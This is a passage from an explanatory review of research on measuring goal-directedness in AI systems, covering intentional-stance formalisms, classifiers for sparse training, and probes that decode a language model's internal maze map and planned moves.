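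*Formalising the intentional stance 1* proves a more general result about policies. It describes a system's goal and beliefs together, as an imagined world in which the system tries to make some success happen at least once. Every policy is optimal in at least one imagined world, and every deterministic policy is the only optimal one in some world. We can construct such a world for any deterministic system by supposing that success becomes impossible as soon as the system departs from its actual behaviour. This supposed belief plays the same role as the 1-or-0 function. The framework's authors suspect that the limits on a system's memory and computation may help to decide which attribution is more natural.

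Some attributions look strange even when they are sensible. Suppose a system needs only one success in two steps, and has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first but never learns whether it did. At the second step, action A would bring another success if the first step succeeded, but only action B can bring a success if it failed. The system should therefore always choose B. An observer who started watching at the second step could consistently say that the system is certain it failed at the first.

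The framework also cannot distinguish between believing that a jar contains seven biscuits and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, because the two are true in exactly the same circumstances. But a machine that stores one may need time to work out the other, and may get it wrong. The form in which it stores information could therefore explain delays and mistakes that the attributed belief alone does not.

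### Training a classifier to find goals

In 2024, Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness from a network's internal activity without identifying the goal. They reasoned that a system rewarded in only a few states has to plan ahead, because most of its steps earn no reward. To represent such a system, they trained a version of Llama 2 on one random token per text, and they compared it with a version trained on every token.

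On a new set of maths problems, the classifier rated the one-token version as most likely to have had sparse training, followed by a ten-token version and then the fully trained version. The classifier's training data had included no ten-token version, so it had learned to detect a property that varies by degree. It identified the fully trained version with over 70% accuracy.

It is less clear what the classifier had detected. The labels relied on a link between sparse training and goals, which is weak for text. A robot rewarded only at the end of a maze has to plan its way there, but a model graded on one random token has nothing to plan. On average, a random token rewards the same predictions as the whole text does. The classifier may therefore have been measuring how much feedback each version received. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed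 when definitions vary so much, and without known cases nobody can check such a classifier.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a broader objection: different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different mechanisms. To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a meaningful test, the classifiers did no better than chance.

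Part of the difficulty is that different lists of weights can produce the same behaviour. If a network has ten units in its middle layer, we can rearrange them in more than 3.6 million ways without changing what the network does, and each arrangement gives a different list. The experiment supports the conclusion that these classifiers couldn't find the task in that list, which is narrower than Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that networks don't directly encode goals. Running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably have identified the task for most of them, and researchers often have more success studying a network's activity while it works than studying its weights.

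### A language model's picture of its maze

Arghal and colleagues used that approach with GPT-OSS-20B, the open-weight model whose attraction to useless keys they also tested. They wanted to know whether the model's wrong moves came from lacking a goal or from misrepresenting where things were. The model received each grid as text, with one token per square, and the grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15.

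They recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about a move. They then trained a small network, called a *probe*, to predict from this activity whether a given square was the model's own position, the goal, a wall or open floor. They applied the probe to every square to draw the map that the activity seemed to contain.

The probe identified roughly 70% of squares correctly, and about 76% at best. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, got 39% right on the same grids. The decoded maps tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, and they showed walls less accurately. But even in the largest grids, the best guesses for the model's position and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

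For each step, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on both the real grid and the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, though this figure depended heavily on the number of walls.

| Wall density | Moves that were right on the real grid | Share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
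| 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (a maze without loops) | 66.6% | 37.4% |

The model made no mistakes in grids without walls. In grids with few walls, nearly all its mistakes were consistent with a slight error in how it represented its own position or the goal's. This explanation accounts for the smallest share of mistakes in the grids where mistakes were most common. If each wall density contributed the same number of moves, only about half of all wrong moves would fit the decoded maps. This may be partly because the probe failed to recover some of the walls, which makes the decoded maps less reliable for mazes.

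Some wrong moves would fit even a badly mistaken map by luck, because at least one of the four possible moves is usually right on any map. A fairer test would compare these figures with the rate for maps that put the goal in a random place. Arghal and colleagues also tried allowing three, five or ten possible positions for the model and the goal, to account for the blur in the decoded maps. The decoded maps then accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grid did. But the more positions an observer allows, the easier it is to find one for which a given move is right, so this result is less impressive than the one for a single map.

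The model's activity also contained information about moves it had yet to make. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its own first guesses to fill in the rest. The decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activity recorded before the model reasoned, and 66.5% from activity recorded afterwards. Guessing would score 25%. But the decoder was better at predicting the next five moves in a row from the earlier activity, getting all five right 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing. The probe's accuracy in reading the map also fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned. Reasoning seems to replace rough information about the whole route with more precise information about the next move.

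If the decoder had been solving the mazes itself, a larger one should have done better. The four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the two-layer one, which suggests that much of the information came from the model.

### From a readable map to a goal

A probe can find information that a system never uses. To show that the model relied on its map, researchers would have to change the map and see the moves change. Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying in activity from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map made no difference. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the one just before the move. This does not establish whether the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves or whether the map is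 only present alongside whatever it does use. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier research on a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, whose internal picture of the board did affect its moves.

If further experiments establish such a link, internal evidence could settle cases that a purely behavioural measure cannot. For example, the mouse scores zero when it runs to where the cheese used to be. If a decoded map still showed the cheese there, the run would make sense as a reasonable move based on out-of-date information. The ability tests by Everitt and colleagues can show that a model falls short of what it could do, but such a map might also show why.

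Researchers still have to use judgement to interpret what a probe finds. Suppose they discover a pattern of activity that appears whenever the door-seeking network approaches a door. Since every door in training was red, the pattern might stand for doors or for red things. The researchers can show the network a blue door and see whether the pattern appears, without letting the network act on what it sees. This is safer than waiting to see what the network does in a real building, but the researchers still have to think of testing a blue door.

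Some goals may lie at least partly outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Its brain might contain a clear representation of yellow things and none of cheese. If cheese is the only yellow thing it ever meets, we can call its goal "cheese" or "something yellow", and a complete record of its brain activity would be consistent with both.
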